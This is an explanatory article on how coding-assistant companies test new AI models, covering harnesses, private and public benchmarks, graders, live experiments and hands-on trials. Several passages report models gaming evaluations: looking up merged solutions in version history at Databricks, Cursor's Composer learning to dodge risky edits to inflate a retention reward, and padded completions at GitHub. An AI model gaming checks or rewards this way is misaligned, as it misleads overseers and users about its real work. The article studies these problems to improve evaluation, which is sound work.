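# How coding-assistant developers test new AI models, and how reliable their tests are

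## Who tests new models, and why their results matter

A coding assistant uses a language model to write, edit or review code. Cursor, Devin, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code are among the best known. A programmer types a request in ordinary language, and the assistant searches the project's files, changes some of them and often runs the program to see whether the change works. The company that runs the model and sells access to it is called the provider. Sometimes the assistant's developer is also the provider, as Anthropic is for Claude Code and the Claude models it uses. Other developers buy access to models from several providers and build their own software around them. When a provider releases a new model, these developers need to know whether it is better than the ones they already use, so they run their own tests, and some publish the results.

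### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer notices that her small invoicing program always leaves the last invoice out of the spreadsheet it exports. She types, "The export drops the last invoice. Fix it." Her message is a small part of what the model receives. The harness, which is the software around the model, adds instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may use, and facts about the project. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in OpenAI's assistant Codex. Before the user's message, Codex inserts a note on which folders the model may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, and the name of the current folder. It then sends everything to the provider's server, which puts the pieces in order, adds a system message that the harness does not control, converts the text into tokens (numbered fragments of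 text that the model operates on), and runs the model.

The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to run. In the invoicing case, the first call might search for the word "export". The harness runs the search, appends the output to the conversation and sends everything to the server again. Later calls might open a file, change a line and run the program's tests. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user instead of another tool call. Bolin notes that one user request could involve hundreds of tool calls. Each call lengthens the prompt, which the harness must keep within the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can handle at once. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

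Codex assembles its request on the user's machine, while every Cursor request passes through Cursor's own servers, where the company builds the final prompt, according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. This happens even when customers use their own API key from the model provider. Two people who pick the same model in different assistants therefore send it rather different text.

The harness also has to suit the model. Heule and Katz give an example from their work at Cursor in *Continually improving our agent harness*. OpenAI trained its models to edit files with patches, which list the lines to remove and add, while Anthropic trained its models to replace one string of text with another. Both companies' models can use either tool, but the unfamiliar one takes extra reasoning and leads to more mistakes. Cursor therefore writes separate prompts and tools for different providers,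 and even for different versions of a model. Cursor is sometimes among the selected customers who get early access to a model before its public release, and its engineers then spend weeks on these adjustments.

### The decision at each release

Developers have to test new models often. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, which draws on traffic through a service that connects applications to hundreds of models, reports that new models come out every week and that high-volume workloads use more than 30 models on average. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, November 2026) reports from Vercel's data that models have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. Vercel's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch sooner than most. Still, at that pace, a developer who took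 two months to evaluate a release would be recommending a model that many others had already stopped using.

The developer has up to three decisions to make about a new model. It can add the model to the menu from which users pick. GitHub's *Under the hood* describes Copilot's menu as a way to let programmers choose the model they prefer for a task. It can make the model the default, which affects everyone who never opens the menu. Or it can route some work to the model automatically. Cursor's documentation describes a router in which a classifier, a small program trained to sort requests, sends simple requests to fast, cheap models and complex ones to the most capable models. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) describes a similar feature, which weighs both the complexity of the request and which models are available at that moment.

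A developer can make these decisions at different times. According to Cursor's *Available models*, users may be able to select a model before the router uses it, because the company adds models to the router's pool as it validates them. In a forum thread, *Which models are behind Cursor Auto mode?*, Cursor says the router chooses based on internal benchmarks, quality scores and current capacity. A model can also leave the menu for reasons unrelated to quality. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed November 12, 2026 as the date.

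### From prompt to grade

To avoid relying on impressions when comparing models, a developer turns requests like the one about the missing invoice into test tasks. According to *An Engineer's Guide to AI Code Model Evals* (Osmani, 2025), such a task contains a prompt, a definition of the desired behavior and a way to measure whether the model achieved it. In the invoice example, the prompt is the programmer's request, and the model starts from a copy of the project that still has the bug. The model succeeds if the program passes a new test, which the model cannot see, and still passes the twenty tests it passed before the change. The new test exports three invoices and checks that the spreadsheet has three rows.

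The tester opens the copy in the harness and sends the prompt. Using its tools, the model finds a loop that stops one item early, corrects it and reports that the export now works. A grading program then runs the twenty-one tests without relying on that report, and all of them pass. If the model had instead changed the export to write the last invoice twice, the new test would have counted four rows and the attempt would have failed.

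A run is one attempt by one model at one task. A model's output varies between runs, so a careful tester runs each task several times. If the model succeeds in four runs out of five, its pass rate on that task is 80%. If the suite has 50 tasks with five runs each, and 180 of the 250 runs succeed, the pass rate for the suite is 72%. Other testers run each task once and report the share of tasks solved.

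The tester also has to choose an effort level, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before and during its answer. At a low level the model might only correct the loop, while at a high level it might also look for the same mistake in other exports, which takes longer and costs more. Replit, another assistant, puts an effort control beside its model menu. A score is hard to interpret without the effort level, so good reports include it. For example, Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that the company's model Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9% at "Max" effort on CursorBench, Cursor's private suite.

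The tests described so far are offline evaluations, which score models on stored tasks. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* compares the usual offline evaluation to a student's exam, with a large codebase, a time limit and a mark that depends on how many tests pass. Online evaluation measures what happens when real users are given different models. The developer might give model A to half of its users and model B to the other half, then compare how much of each model's code users keep. Heule and Katz describe the measures Cursor uses in online experiments that compare versions of its harness. One is the share of the assistant's changes that remain in the user's project after fixed intervals. Another is a separate language model's judgment, based on the user's replies, of whether the work was satisfactory. Moving on to the next feature counts as a good sign, and pasting in an error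 report counts as a bad one.

Jain says in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the company needs both offline and online evaluation because some output looks correct to a grader but feels worse to users. The invoice fix could pass all twenty-one tests and still rewrite half the file for no reason. Online evaluation can catch that, but it needs users. Heule and Katz say that in the weeks before a launch, Cursor relies on offline tests and on its own staff trying the model.

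### Two published benchmarks

Private results usually appear next to scores on public tests, and two families of public tests matter most for coding assistants. One of them, SWE-bench, consists of repairs to real software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, began with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported issue, added or altered tests, and made at least one failing test pass. The model gets the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the codebase from before the repair, which averages 438,000 lines, and must produce a patch. The task counts as resolved only if the patch applies cleanly and all the associated tests pass, both those that failed because of the bug and those that check that existing features still work. The score is the percentage of tasks resolved.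 Most reports now use SWE-bench Verified. According to SWE-bench, this is a subset of 500 tasks, created with OpenAI, in which human reviewers checked that the issue is clear, the tests are correct and the task is solvable. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, say that an experienced engineer could complete about 90% of these repairs in under an hour each.

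Terminal-Bench tests work in a command line, the text window in which programmers type instructions to a computer. Its tasks include compiling code, training models and configuring systems. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each consists of a written instruction, a sealed software environment, a set of tests that check the outcome, and a worked solution showing that the task can be done. In one task, quoted in Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, the model must use laboratory measurements of a graphene sample to find the positions and shapes of two peaks, then save them to a file in a set format. The leaderboard lists each score under both the model and the harness, because the harness can affect the score substantially, and scores are usually averaged over several runs through the tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks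 AI progress, warns that some harnesses set the effort level themselves, in ways an outside evaluator can neither see nor correct. Because the benchmark has so few tasks, a single result can noticeably change a score. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 passed 58.33% of a portion of the benchmark, or 21 of 36 tasks. One more success would have raised that score by almost three points.

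### The testers

Larger companies employ people to test models. Nate Schmidt evaluates them at Cursor, and according to Anthropic's profile of him, colleagues and customers ask him for his view of new releases. GitHub has described running more than 4,000 offline tests, most of them automatically as part of the checks on its own code. It also switches some of its employees to a candidate model and monitors how they get on with it. Companies like these have recordings of real requests, engineers to write graders, and enough users for online experiments. They also sell the products in which the models compete, and Cursor offers its own models alongside those of other developers.

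Small tool makers have less of all this, but even a modest tool can gather a lot of evidence. Copilot Arena, an extension for a popular code editor, suggests code and records which of two suggestions the programmer prefers. According to AIhub's *Copilot Arena* (2025), more than 11,000 people had downloaded it by April 2025, and it had collected over 25,000 comparisons. Its makers had also used it to test two models before their release, one of them from the French provider Mistral AI.

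Individual developers also try new models on their own work and post what they find. Most of this testing is hands-on trial, meaning unscripted use on real or personal tasks, judged by impression. Developers call it a "vibe check". In a GitHub guide to choosing models for Copilot, the developers consulted agreed almost unanimously that the best way to evaluate a model is to use it. These testers know their codebases well and can tell a clumsy fix from a good one. But each person tries only a few tasks, seldom repeats any of them, and nearly always knows which model is answering.

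### Who relies on the results

Users rely on test results most directly. Someone who picks a model from the menu may read a few test reports first, whereas someone who leaves the choice to Cursor's router is relying on Cursor's tests and, by default, does not see which model answered. Buyers also rely on test results, and their choices affect more people, since an administrator can decide which models a whole team may use. Providers learn from testers where a model fails, and they also use favorable verdicts as advertising. Anthropic published its account of Schmidt's work on its site and called Cursor "an unusually neutral judge".

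People also use these scores to judge how fast AI is advancing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, includes both SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench in its chapter on technical performance. Such scores have risen steeply. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues found that the best model they tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench. In June 2025, Brand and Denain cited a score of more than 60% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude 3.7. The models had plainly improved a great deal, but the test conditions had also changed. Claude 2 was tested on the full set of tasks and wrote its patches from files picked out by a simple search program, while Claude 3.7 was tested on the hand-checked subset, inside a harness with tools for finding and editing files.

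A coding-assistant developer who compares two models in the same week can avoid the largest of these differences, but not the smaller ones. Suppose model A passes 180 of the 250 runs in the invented suite and model B passes 170. A may be better at programming. It may also have had a more suitable harness, a higher effort level, or ten lucky runs, or the provider may have been running B on overloaded servers that afternoon. When the developer says that A beats B, what has anyone learned about the models, and how much of it will still hold for another user next month?

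## How coding-assistant companies build and score private tests

The conclusions a developer can draw from a test score depend on choices it made before the new model arrived. The developer has to find the tasks, word the prompts, decide what software the model will work in and write a grader, then replace the tasks when they go out of date. Most developers use a private suite, a fixed set of test tasks that they keep wholly or partly unpublished, so outsiders can check few of these choices. Several companies have described their methods, though, and Cursor has explained almost every step for its suite, CursorBench.

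### Turning finished work into tasks

Cursor finds its tasks with a tool called Cursor Blame, which takes code that an engineer has committed (saved to the project's permanent record) and traces it to the request that led the assistant to write it. The request supplies the prompt, and the committed code supplies a reference solution. Many of the tasks come from Cursor's own codebase, according to Jain. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) paraphrases Sasha Rush, a Cursor researcher, as saying that engineers record the real questions they ask the model and the pull requests they submit as answers, and that these pairs become the benchmark after some cleaning.

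This source is attractive mainly because it reduces contamination, the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. A provider that collects public code from the web will not find Cursor's private code there. But every run sends the prompt and parts of the code to the provider's servers, so the tasks stay secret only if the provider does not train on what it receives. Cursor can also be the source of a leak. LLM Reference, a site that compiles benchmark results, notes that Cursor has disclosed a training-data advantage for one model, Grok 4.5, and warns readers against treating that model's scores as neutral evidence.

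Working from committed code also excludes requests that engineers gave up on after the assistant failed, because there is no committed code to trace. The suite therefore probably has too few of the requests on which existing models fail completely, which are the ones where a new model could make the most difference. The engineers also build a coding assistant for a living and use it all day, so their requests may be a poor guide to how a model would handle a hospital's twenty-year-old billing system.

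### Vague prompts and false leads

Cursor's test prompts are short, but the tasks require large code changes. The company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes one of its own models, gives a median prompt length of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for the public benchmarks examined. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with medians of 7 to 10 for SWE-bench Verified and a multilingual version of SWE-bench.

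One published task shows how much the model has to work out. An engineer reports that a program tried a scoring step three times and ended with an error about three failed attempts, even though the second and third had succeeded. The engineer points the model to 35 lines of code and the server logs, and asks it to "check if there is some bug in this". The logs contain unrelated warnings. The fault is in a build tool that translates the code into an older form of the language before it runs. The translated code doesn't clear a stored error between attempts, so the error from the first attempt reappears after the later ones succeed. Following the warnings would waste time, and a model might miss the fault if it read only the original code.

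Other tasks depend on interpreting the user correctly. Anthropic describes two of them in its profile of Schmidt, the Cursor engineer who evaluates new models. One consists of a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress when a program failed, and the single word "fix". The model has to guess what the user wants, find the cause of the failure, and check its own repair. In the other, the user blames the wrong module, and Schmidt's team checks whether the model questions the diagnosis or starts changing code that already works. A suite also needs tasks in which the user blames the right module, because a model that habitually contradicts people could pass the second task without using good judgment.

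Cursor has separate, smaller evaluations for behavior that a correct final result can hide. One tests whether the model starts changing files when a question calls only for an answer. Another measures how well the model takes new instructions into account when it is interrupted partway through a task.

### Running, grading and replacing the tasks

For each task, Cursor sets up the codebase in a virtual machine and runs its assistant just as it would for a customer. The score therefore reflects both the model and Cursor's harness, which makes it more useful to Cursor in deciding which models to offer than to a reader who uses a different assistant. Cursor runs the full set of tasks several times and averages the results. It also records cost, time and the number of tokens, and its leaderboard lists each effort level separately.

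Grading is harder, because a vague request has many good answers. A fixed set of tests may reject a sound solution that names a function differently. Cursor instead uses agentic graders, language models that can examine the work step by step and accept more than one approach. Jain says these graders score the tasks reliably but gives no error rate. Engineers at the data company Databricks built their own private suite and decided against letting a language model judge correctness. Gaba, Mathur and colleagues explain in *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase* that in their experience it "rewards sounding right over being right". The engineers instead run the tests that accompanied the original code change. Some of those tests demanded one exact piece of text and failed models that had done the job another way, so the engineers rewrote them by hand.

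Neither kind of grader reliably detects when a model has found the answer instead of working it out. At Databricks, engineers read the records of a few early runs whose scores looked too good. Every task came from a change already merged into the project, so the finished code was still in the version history, where a model with command-line access could look it up. The engineers then blocked access to the history during each run. Schmidt's team at Cursor had a similar suspicion about Claude Fable 5, read its reasoning on the hardest tasks, and concluded that the model had earned its score. Because a surprising result prompts this kind of check, a model that cheated but got an ordinary score might never be checked.

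Cursor refreshes the suite every few months, partly because engineers keep giving the assistant bigger jobs and partly because models get better at the old ones. According to Cursor's changelog, version 3.0 had editing, restructuring and bug-fixing tasks. Version 3.1 added planning and code review, and changed the grading criteria for some of the existing tasks. Version 4.0 added much longer problems, and 4.1 gave the assistant more time to finish. Any of these changes can raise or lower a model's score even if the model hasn't changed, so a comparison over time is fair only if Cursor reruns the older models on the new version.

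Even the longest tasks in version 3 ended within a single session, according to Jain. Tasks that depend on outside services are also hard to include, because those services may respond differently the next time.

### Grading code as a maintainer would

Cognition, which makes the coding assistant Devin, put most of its effort into the grader. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) set out to test whether a project's maintainers would accept the code, which passing tests cannot show. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks, drawing on 36 repositories they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The full set, Extended, has 150 tasks, so it took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Main contains the hardest 100 tasks, and Diamond the hardest 50. Cursor gets its raw material with little extra effort, from work its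 engineers already do.

The prompts are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, a later public benchmark in the SWE-bench family. Each prompt comes with the project's general rules on tests and style. The maintainer then writes a rubric, a list of criteria that the solution either meets or fails. Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would reject code that fails them. The others cover qualities such as readability, which improve the code but don't determine whether it is accepted. Cognition checks the criteria in several ways, each of which is fallible.

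| What the grader checks | How it checks | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the code does what the task asks | Runs hidden tests | The tests may insist on one way of solving the problem |
| The same, for open-ended tasks | A language model adapts the tests to the solution's names and wording, then the grader runs them | The adapted tests may become too lenient |
| Whether the project still builds and follows its style rules | Runs the project's own commands | The commands catch only the faults they cover |
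| Whether the model's own tests are meaningful | Runs them on the original code, where they should fail | A test may fail there for an irrelevant reason, such as a function that does not exist yet |
| Whether the change stays within bounds | Compares the files and number of lines changed with set limits | A good repair may need one more file |
| Code quality | A language model reads the change with written instructions | Its taste may differ from the maintainer's |

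A solution that fails any blocker gets zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. If w is the weight of a criterion, and p is 1 when the solution meets that criterion and 0 when it does not, the rule for n criteria is:

**score = 0, if the solution fails any blocker**

**score = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ), if it passes them all**

Lu and colleagues describe the second line only as a "weighted aggregate". Dividing by the total weight is the simplest way to get the percentages they report.

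The maintainer of the invoicing program whose export drops the last invoice might write a rubric with five criteria. A model might then correct the loop but add a test that checks only that the spreadsheet exists. The broken program also produced a spreadsheet, so the test passes on the old code when it should fail.

| Criterion | Blocker? | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden test finds every invoice | Yes | 4 | Yes |
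| The existing tests still pass | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| The change touches only the export code and its tests | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| The model's own test fails on the old code | No | 2 | No |
| The code follows the project's conventions | No | 1 | Yes |

The solution passes all three blockers and meets criteria worth 8 of the 10 points, so it scores 80%. If the model had also tidied up an unrelated file, it would have failed the third criterion and scored zero, even though the export would have worked just as well.

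Cognition runs each model five times at every effort level. If the five runs on this task score 80%, 80%, 100%, 80% and 0%, the average score is 68%, while the pass rate, which counts only whether a solution clears the blockers, is 80%. Cognition averages each measure this way for each effort level and reports the model's score at its best level. Because the averages are slightly uncertain, choosing the best one tends to overstate a model's score, more so for a model with five effort levels than for one with two.

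Scores depend heavily on which criteria the maintainer makes blockers. In one real task, the model has to write a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning in the program. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. Users would see the same text either way, but this fails a blocker. Lu and colleagues explain that if someone later changed where LOG_WARNING sends its output, only the first line would go to the new place. Many reviewers would probably agree, though some would accept the code and ask for a small correction. The scoring rule doesn't allow for that, so this patch gets zero, the same score as one that does nothing.

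To find weak criteria, each task's author first tries to get a good score with a deliberately wrong or lazy solution, then writes a valid solution very different from the reference to see whether the rubric rejects it. Cognition also has Devin look for ways to cheat. The author must write four solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out as they should. A Cognition researcher reviews every task.

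Cognition does not publish the tasks, but they come from public projects, where a model with internet access may be able to find a solution. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, this later version of the test gives a score of zero to runs flagged for unfair use of the internet.

### The claim of 81% fewer errors

Cognition says this work gives FrontierCode an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-bench Pro. A false positive here is a wrong solution that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a good solution that it rejects. Later in the announcement, Lu and colleagues apply the 81% figure to "misclassification errors", which they define to include both kinds, and compare FrontierCode with "other leading benchmarks" in general. These are different claims, and it would be a coincidence if 81% were right for both. Lu and colleagues base the figure on an analysis of agent trajectories,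 the step-by-step records of what the models did. They do not say how many records they analyzed or who decided that a grader's verdict was wrong.

Noqta reports that another company, Datacurve, audited SWE-bench Pro by collecting 789 runs on 30 of its tasks and having a language model judge whether each patch did what the task asked. By that standard, the benchmark had a false-positive rate of 8.5% and a false-negative rate of 24.0%. An 81% reduction would lower the false-positive rate to about 1.6%, but it would not fix the much larger problem in this audit, good solutions that the benchmark rejected. The audit's percentages also include any mistakes the language model made.

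### A suite built from one repository

A company that uses coding assistants but doesn't develop them can also build a test suite, with a narrower aim. Fullscript wanted to know which setup worked best on the code for its service that interprets patients' lab results for health practitioners. Its engineers sorted six months of code changes by the part of the system they affected and built 36 tasks in roughly matching proportions, with extra weight for risky areas. The model writes code in 23 of the tasks. In the other 13, it reviews code, answers questions about the project or plans a design, work that public benchmarks rarely include.

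Before adding a coding task to the set, engineers confirm that its hidden test fails on the old code and passes once they apply the known fix. This check removes tasks that no one could solve and those where the old code already passes. It does not show that the test would accept a different, equally good fix.

For each run, Fullscript reports whether the model fully solved the task and gives a score from 0 to 100. The score estimates how much of the work an engineer who picked up the attempt would find already done. A patch that edits the right file and passes half the tests earns partial credit, whereas FrontierCode would give it none. But a breach of clinical safety or of the data format that other systems rely on reduces the score to zero, even if every test passes. Part of the score depends on how closely the code resembles the known fix, which puts an original solution at a disadvantage.

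The first comparison covered three Claude models. Sonnet 4.6 solved 22 of the 36 tasks, Opus 4.8 solved 21 and Haiku 4.5 solved 16. Their averages on the second measure were much closer, at 89.4, 88.6 and 84.9, because even failed attempts had usually completed a good part of the work. Most of the tasks were routine and did little to distinguish the models. The differences came mainly from a few tasks with a hidden trap, such as a rule that applies in several places at once. A suite that matches the real mix of work will therefore have only a handful of tasks that separate good models from very good ones.

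Fullscript ran each task once per model. When it retested the Claude models with their add-on instructions switched off, Opus solved 26 tasks and Sonnet 24, reversing their earlier order. The change in setup may explain some of that, but the company says the noise in single runs is still larger than the gaps between models. It still made Sonnet its default because Sonnet cost less than half as much as Opus and the quality was about equal. That was a reasonable decision, but evidence this weak would not support a public ranking.

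The second comparison also included two models from Chinese companies. Fullscript used an Anthropic model to judge free-text answers. On code review, Anthropic's Sonnet passed all five tasks and Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Next passed none. Qwen may be poor at reviewing code, or the judge may give higher scores to prose that resembles its own, as Sonnet's reviews might. Fullscript acknowledges this possible bias but did not correct for it. Having people grade a sample of the same answers would show how much the bias affects the scores.

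### Experiments on live traffic

Stored tasks cannot show whether users are better off, so companies also run online evaluations. Cursor ran one on semantic search, a tool that finds code by its meaning. A programmer or a model can ask where a project handles logins, and the tool may find the right file even if it doesn't contain the word "login". Both groups of users had the same model, but one group's assistant had only ordinary text search. Heule, Jia and Jain report in *Improving agent with semantic search* that the share of the assistant's code that stayed in users' projects was 0.3% higher with the tool. In projects with at least 1,000 files, the gain was 2.6%. Without the tool, dissatisfied follow-up requests rose by 2.2%.

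In an offline test with questions about codebases, the same tool had raised accuracy by 12.5% on average. The two results are compatible because the offline questions were all about finding information, while many requests in live traffic need no search. If the tool improves the outcome by 3% on one request in ten and does nothing for the rest, the average gain is 0.3%. The result also depends on what is measured. When GitHub gave a similar tool to Copilot's coding agent, its tests found that tasks took 2% less time, with no change in quality, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026).

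Detecting a small effect takes a great many users. Suppose users keep 80% of an assistant's edits and a change raises this to 80.3%. By the usual statistical standards, a company would need about 280,000 edits in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase. Cursor and GitHub can collect that many, but a small tool maker usually cannot and could detect only much larger differences.

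Companies use the same method to compare models. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a test of an updated version of Cursor's model Composer 1.5 among users who let Cursor's router choose the model. Edits by the new version were 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, so some users may have been happier because they waited less, rather than because the code was better. The experiment cannot separate these two effects.

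Retained code is a useful signal because users produce it without filling in a survey, and because deleting bad code is in their own interest. But a model can raise its retention rate by avoiding difficult tasks. In a hypothetical test, two models each receive 100 requests. Model A makes edits for 90 of them and users keep 72, a rate of 80%. Model B asks questions whenever a task looks difficult, so it makes edits for only 50 and users keep 45, a rate of 90%. B has the higher retention rate despite doing much less work. Cursor had a similar problem while training Composer on users' reactions. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking for clarification, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

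GitHub had a related problem with the suggestions that Copilot offers as a programmer types. It first optimized for the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that users accept. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favor many short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little typing. GitHub now also counts the characters that users accept and leave in place. This favors longer suggestions, so GitHub also has to watch for padding. An early version of its training produced completions that were too long and full of comments.

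After a new completion model has been through offline tests and staff trials, GitHub runs an experiment with users. Users test some models through Copilot's automatic selection. GitHub's *Evaluation models in auto for individual plans* says that automatic selection may give customers evaluation models, which they can turn off in their settings. The notice does not cover enterprise users. Since June 2026, people on the Free and Student plans have only been able to use automatic selection, according to GitHub's *Changes to model selection for Free and Student plans* (2026). GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection* explains that users can still see which model wrote each response, so a well-known name could affect how they judge the response.

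The router makes these comparisons harder to interpret because it does not assign requests at random. If it sends an evaluation model mostly simple requests, that model's code will survive more often simply because the requests are easier. Assigning models at random among similar requests solves this problem, but the data would still lack enterprise users, who may well have the largest codebases. Their absence matters because in Cursor's experiment the effect on large codebases was almost nine times the average.

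## Hands-on trials before and after a release

Before a model is released, a developer can't yet run online experiments, but it can add its own engineers' impressions to the scores from its private suite. These impressions are quick to gather and cover things that no one thought to put in the suite, but they are easily swayed.

### A few days with an unreleased model

Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how four companies tried Claude Opus 4.6 shortly before its release in February 2026. Two, bolt.new and Lovable, make tools that build apps from a written request. The others were the online-shopping company Shopify and Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. The companies had the model for a few days, so engineers cleared their calendars and started with their hardest problems. They needed to find out what it did well, where it failed, and whether they could offer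 it to their own users on release day. Anthropic chose whom to quote, and most of what it quotes is praise.

At bolt.new, the testers opened a Slack channel for the trial but held back their first impressions to avoid biasing one another. This takes no extra effort and makes the impressions more reliable. If eight out of ten engineers separately prefer the new model, the company has eight independent opinions, but it may have little more than one if they all read an excited message first. By the end of the first day, the team had a shared document with specific observations and links to the apps they had built. Meanwhile, an automated suite scored the model on bug fixing, understanding of a codebase, and the quality and look of what it built.

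At Lovable, too, the team that manages its models ran benchmarks on design and complex tasks, while engineers booked time for "vibe checks", in which they built apps and noted where the model did better or worse than they expected. Alexandre Pesant, an engineering lead, went back to a side project about subway routes where earlier models had got stuck, and Opus 4.6 got further. But he had set the effort level to maximum, so some of the progress may have come from that if the earlier models had run at a lower setting.

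Some early access is much shorter. Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI invited five developers to its headquarters. One of them, Simon Willison, says they signed a non-disclosure agreement and spent a couple of paid hours trying the model while a camera crew filmed them. That is long enough to form a first impression, but not to learn what maintaining code written by the model is like.

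### What testers notice

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues surveyed 51 people, most of them technical, about how they try out models (*From Feelings to Metrics*, 2026). Of these, 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When asked what benchmarks fail to measure, respondents most often chose how well a model fits their workflow and style. They were volunteers from social media, so they were probably more interested in testing models than most programmers are.

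The coding assistant Amp publishes notes on such differences when it changes models. According to Amp's *Opus 4.7*, the previous version, Opus 4.6, would often fill in details missing from a vague request and start working. This sometimes helped, but the model also sometimes confidently solved a related problem instead of the user's. Opus 4.7 follows the prompt more closely and is less likely to turn "fix this case" into "fix every related case". Users may reasonably disagree about which they prefer. In the Opus 4.6 trial, Paulo Arruda of Shopify asked the model to move something into another menu, and was delighted when it added many details he hadn't asked for.

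People also notice needless work when they use a model. Amp's *Opus 4.8* reports that Opus 4.7 sometimes built a more elaborate solution than the task needed, and sometimes carried on when a command's output already indicated a problem. Opus 4.8 makes smaller changes and checks its work more. Hidden tests don't penalize extra code, but the programmer has to read it.

Because these judgments depend on what the tester wants, they may not hold for other people. Itzhak and colleagues tested this with short Python problems and four invented users, from a beginner to an advanced developer. A correct answer beat an incorrect one, and when both were right or both wrong, the researchers used language models to judge which suited the user better. With the original prompts, GPT-5.1 won only 3% of comparisons with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B when the user was a beginner, because it tends to give brief answers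 while the smaller model explains like a tutor. GPT-5.1 won 77% when the researchers rewrote the prompts to suit the beginner, but only 6% when they reworded them neutrally. For the advanced developer, tailoring the prompts to the user lowered its share of wins from 91% to 58%. A small comparison of the language models' judgments with people's was inconclusive for the rewritten prompts, so the exact figures are doubtful. Still, an expert's enthusiasm for a model is weak evidence that a beginner will like it, especially if the two would phrase their requests differently.

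### Retesting what the old model failed

As a personal test, Nate Schmidt of Cursor connects different models to a space-flight simulator and asks them in one line to build a rocket and land it on the moon. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus tried for twelve to sixteen hours. It ran out of fuel in orbit, added a lot more, and then could not get the heavier rocket out of the atmosphere. A few weeks later, Schmidt gave the same prompt to Claude Fable 5, which planned a flight to orbit first to collect data for the next attempt. It landed on the moon within a couple of hours.

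Schmidt gave both models the same prompt and read the transcript, which showed a difference in planning as well as in the result. But he ran each model only once. If each model landed in half of its runs, the first would fail and the second succeed in one out of four such comparisons. Opus failed many times within its run, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but a model that starts with a bad plan may stick to it for hours and do better after a fresh start.

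The Opus 4.6 trial included a similar retest. A developer at bolt.new had a bug in a graph that the previous model had failed to fix at least five times. Opus 4.6 found the cause on its first try: the program was sending eight searches to a customer database at once, and other requests were bypassing the limit on how many it could send. The developer could check this explanation against the code, so the result is good evidence that the new model can solve this kind of problem. It is much weaker evidence about which model is better overall, because the old model automatically scores zero on problems chosen from its own failures.

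Suppose two equally good models each solve 80 of a developer's 100 problems, and whether one model fails a problem is unrelated to whether the other does. The new model will then solve 80% of the problems in each row of this table.

| | New model solves | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model solves** | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| **Old model fails** | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

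A developer who retests only the 20 problems that the old model failed will see the new model win 16 to 0. This test omits another 16 problems that only the old model can solve. The new model's apparent advantage shrinks if the models have similar weaknesses, and disappears if they fail exactly the same 20 problems.

A new model can look better by luck even when it is identical to the old one. If each has an even chance of solving any problem on any run, the old model will fail about 50 of the 100 on its first try. The new model will solve about 25 of those, but so would the old model on a second try. Using problems that the old model has failed repeatedly, as in the bolt.new case, mostly rules this out, since a model with an even chance would fail five times in a row only once in 32. But to find the 16 problems missing from the test, the developer also has to include problems that the old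 model solved.

Researchers have seen this kind of bias in older language tests. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues removed the questions that were easy for a chosen model and tested 18 models on the rest. The ranking depended on which model they had used to choose the questions, and models built on the same base as that model did especially badly.

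### Expectations and first impressions

Testers in an early-access trial know which model they are using, and usually expect it to be better than the last one. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered people a choice between two models, one rated five stars for performance and the other rated three stars. Both were secretly GPT-4o mini. Among the 173 participants who also saw energy ratings, 68 chose the three-star model, which had the better energy rating. They reported lower satisfaction than those who chose the five-star model (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and lower quality (5.00 against 5.33). Because people chose for themselves, the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how generously they rate things.

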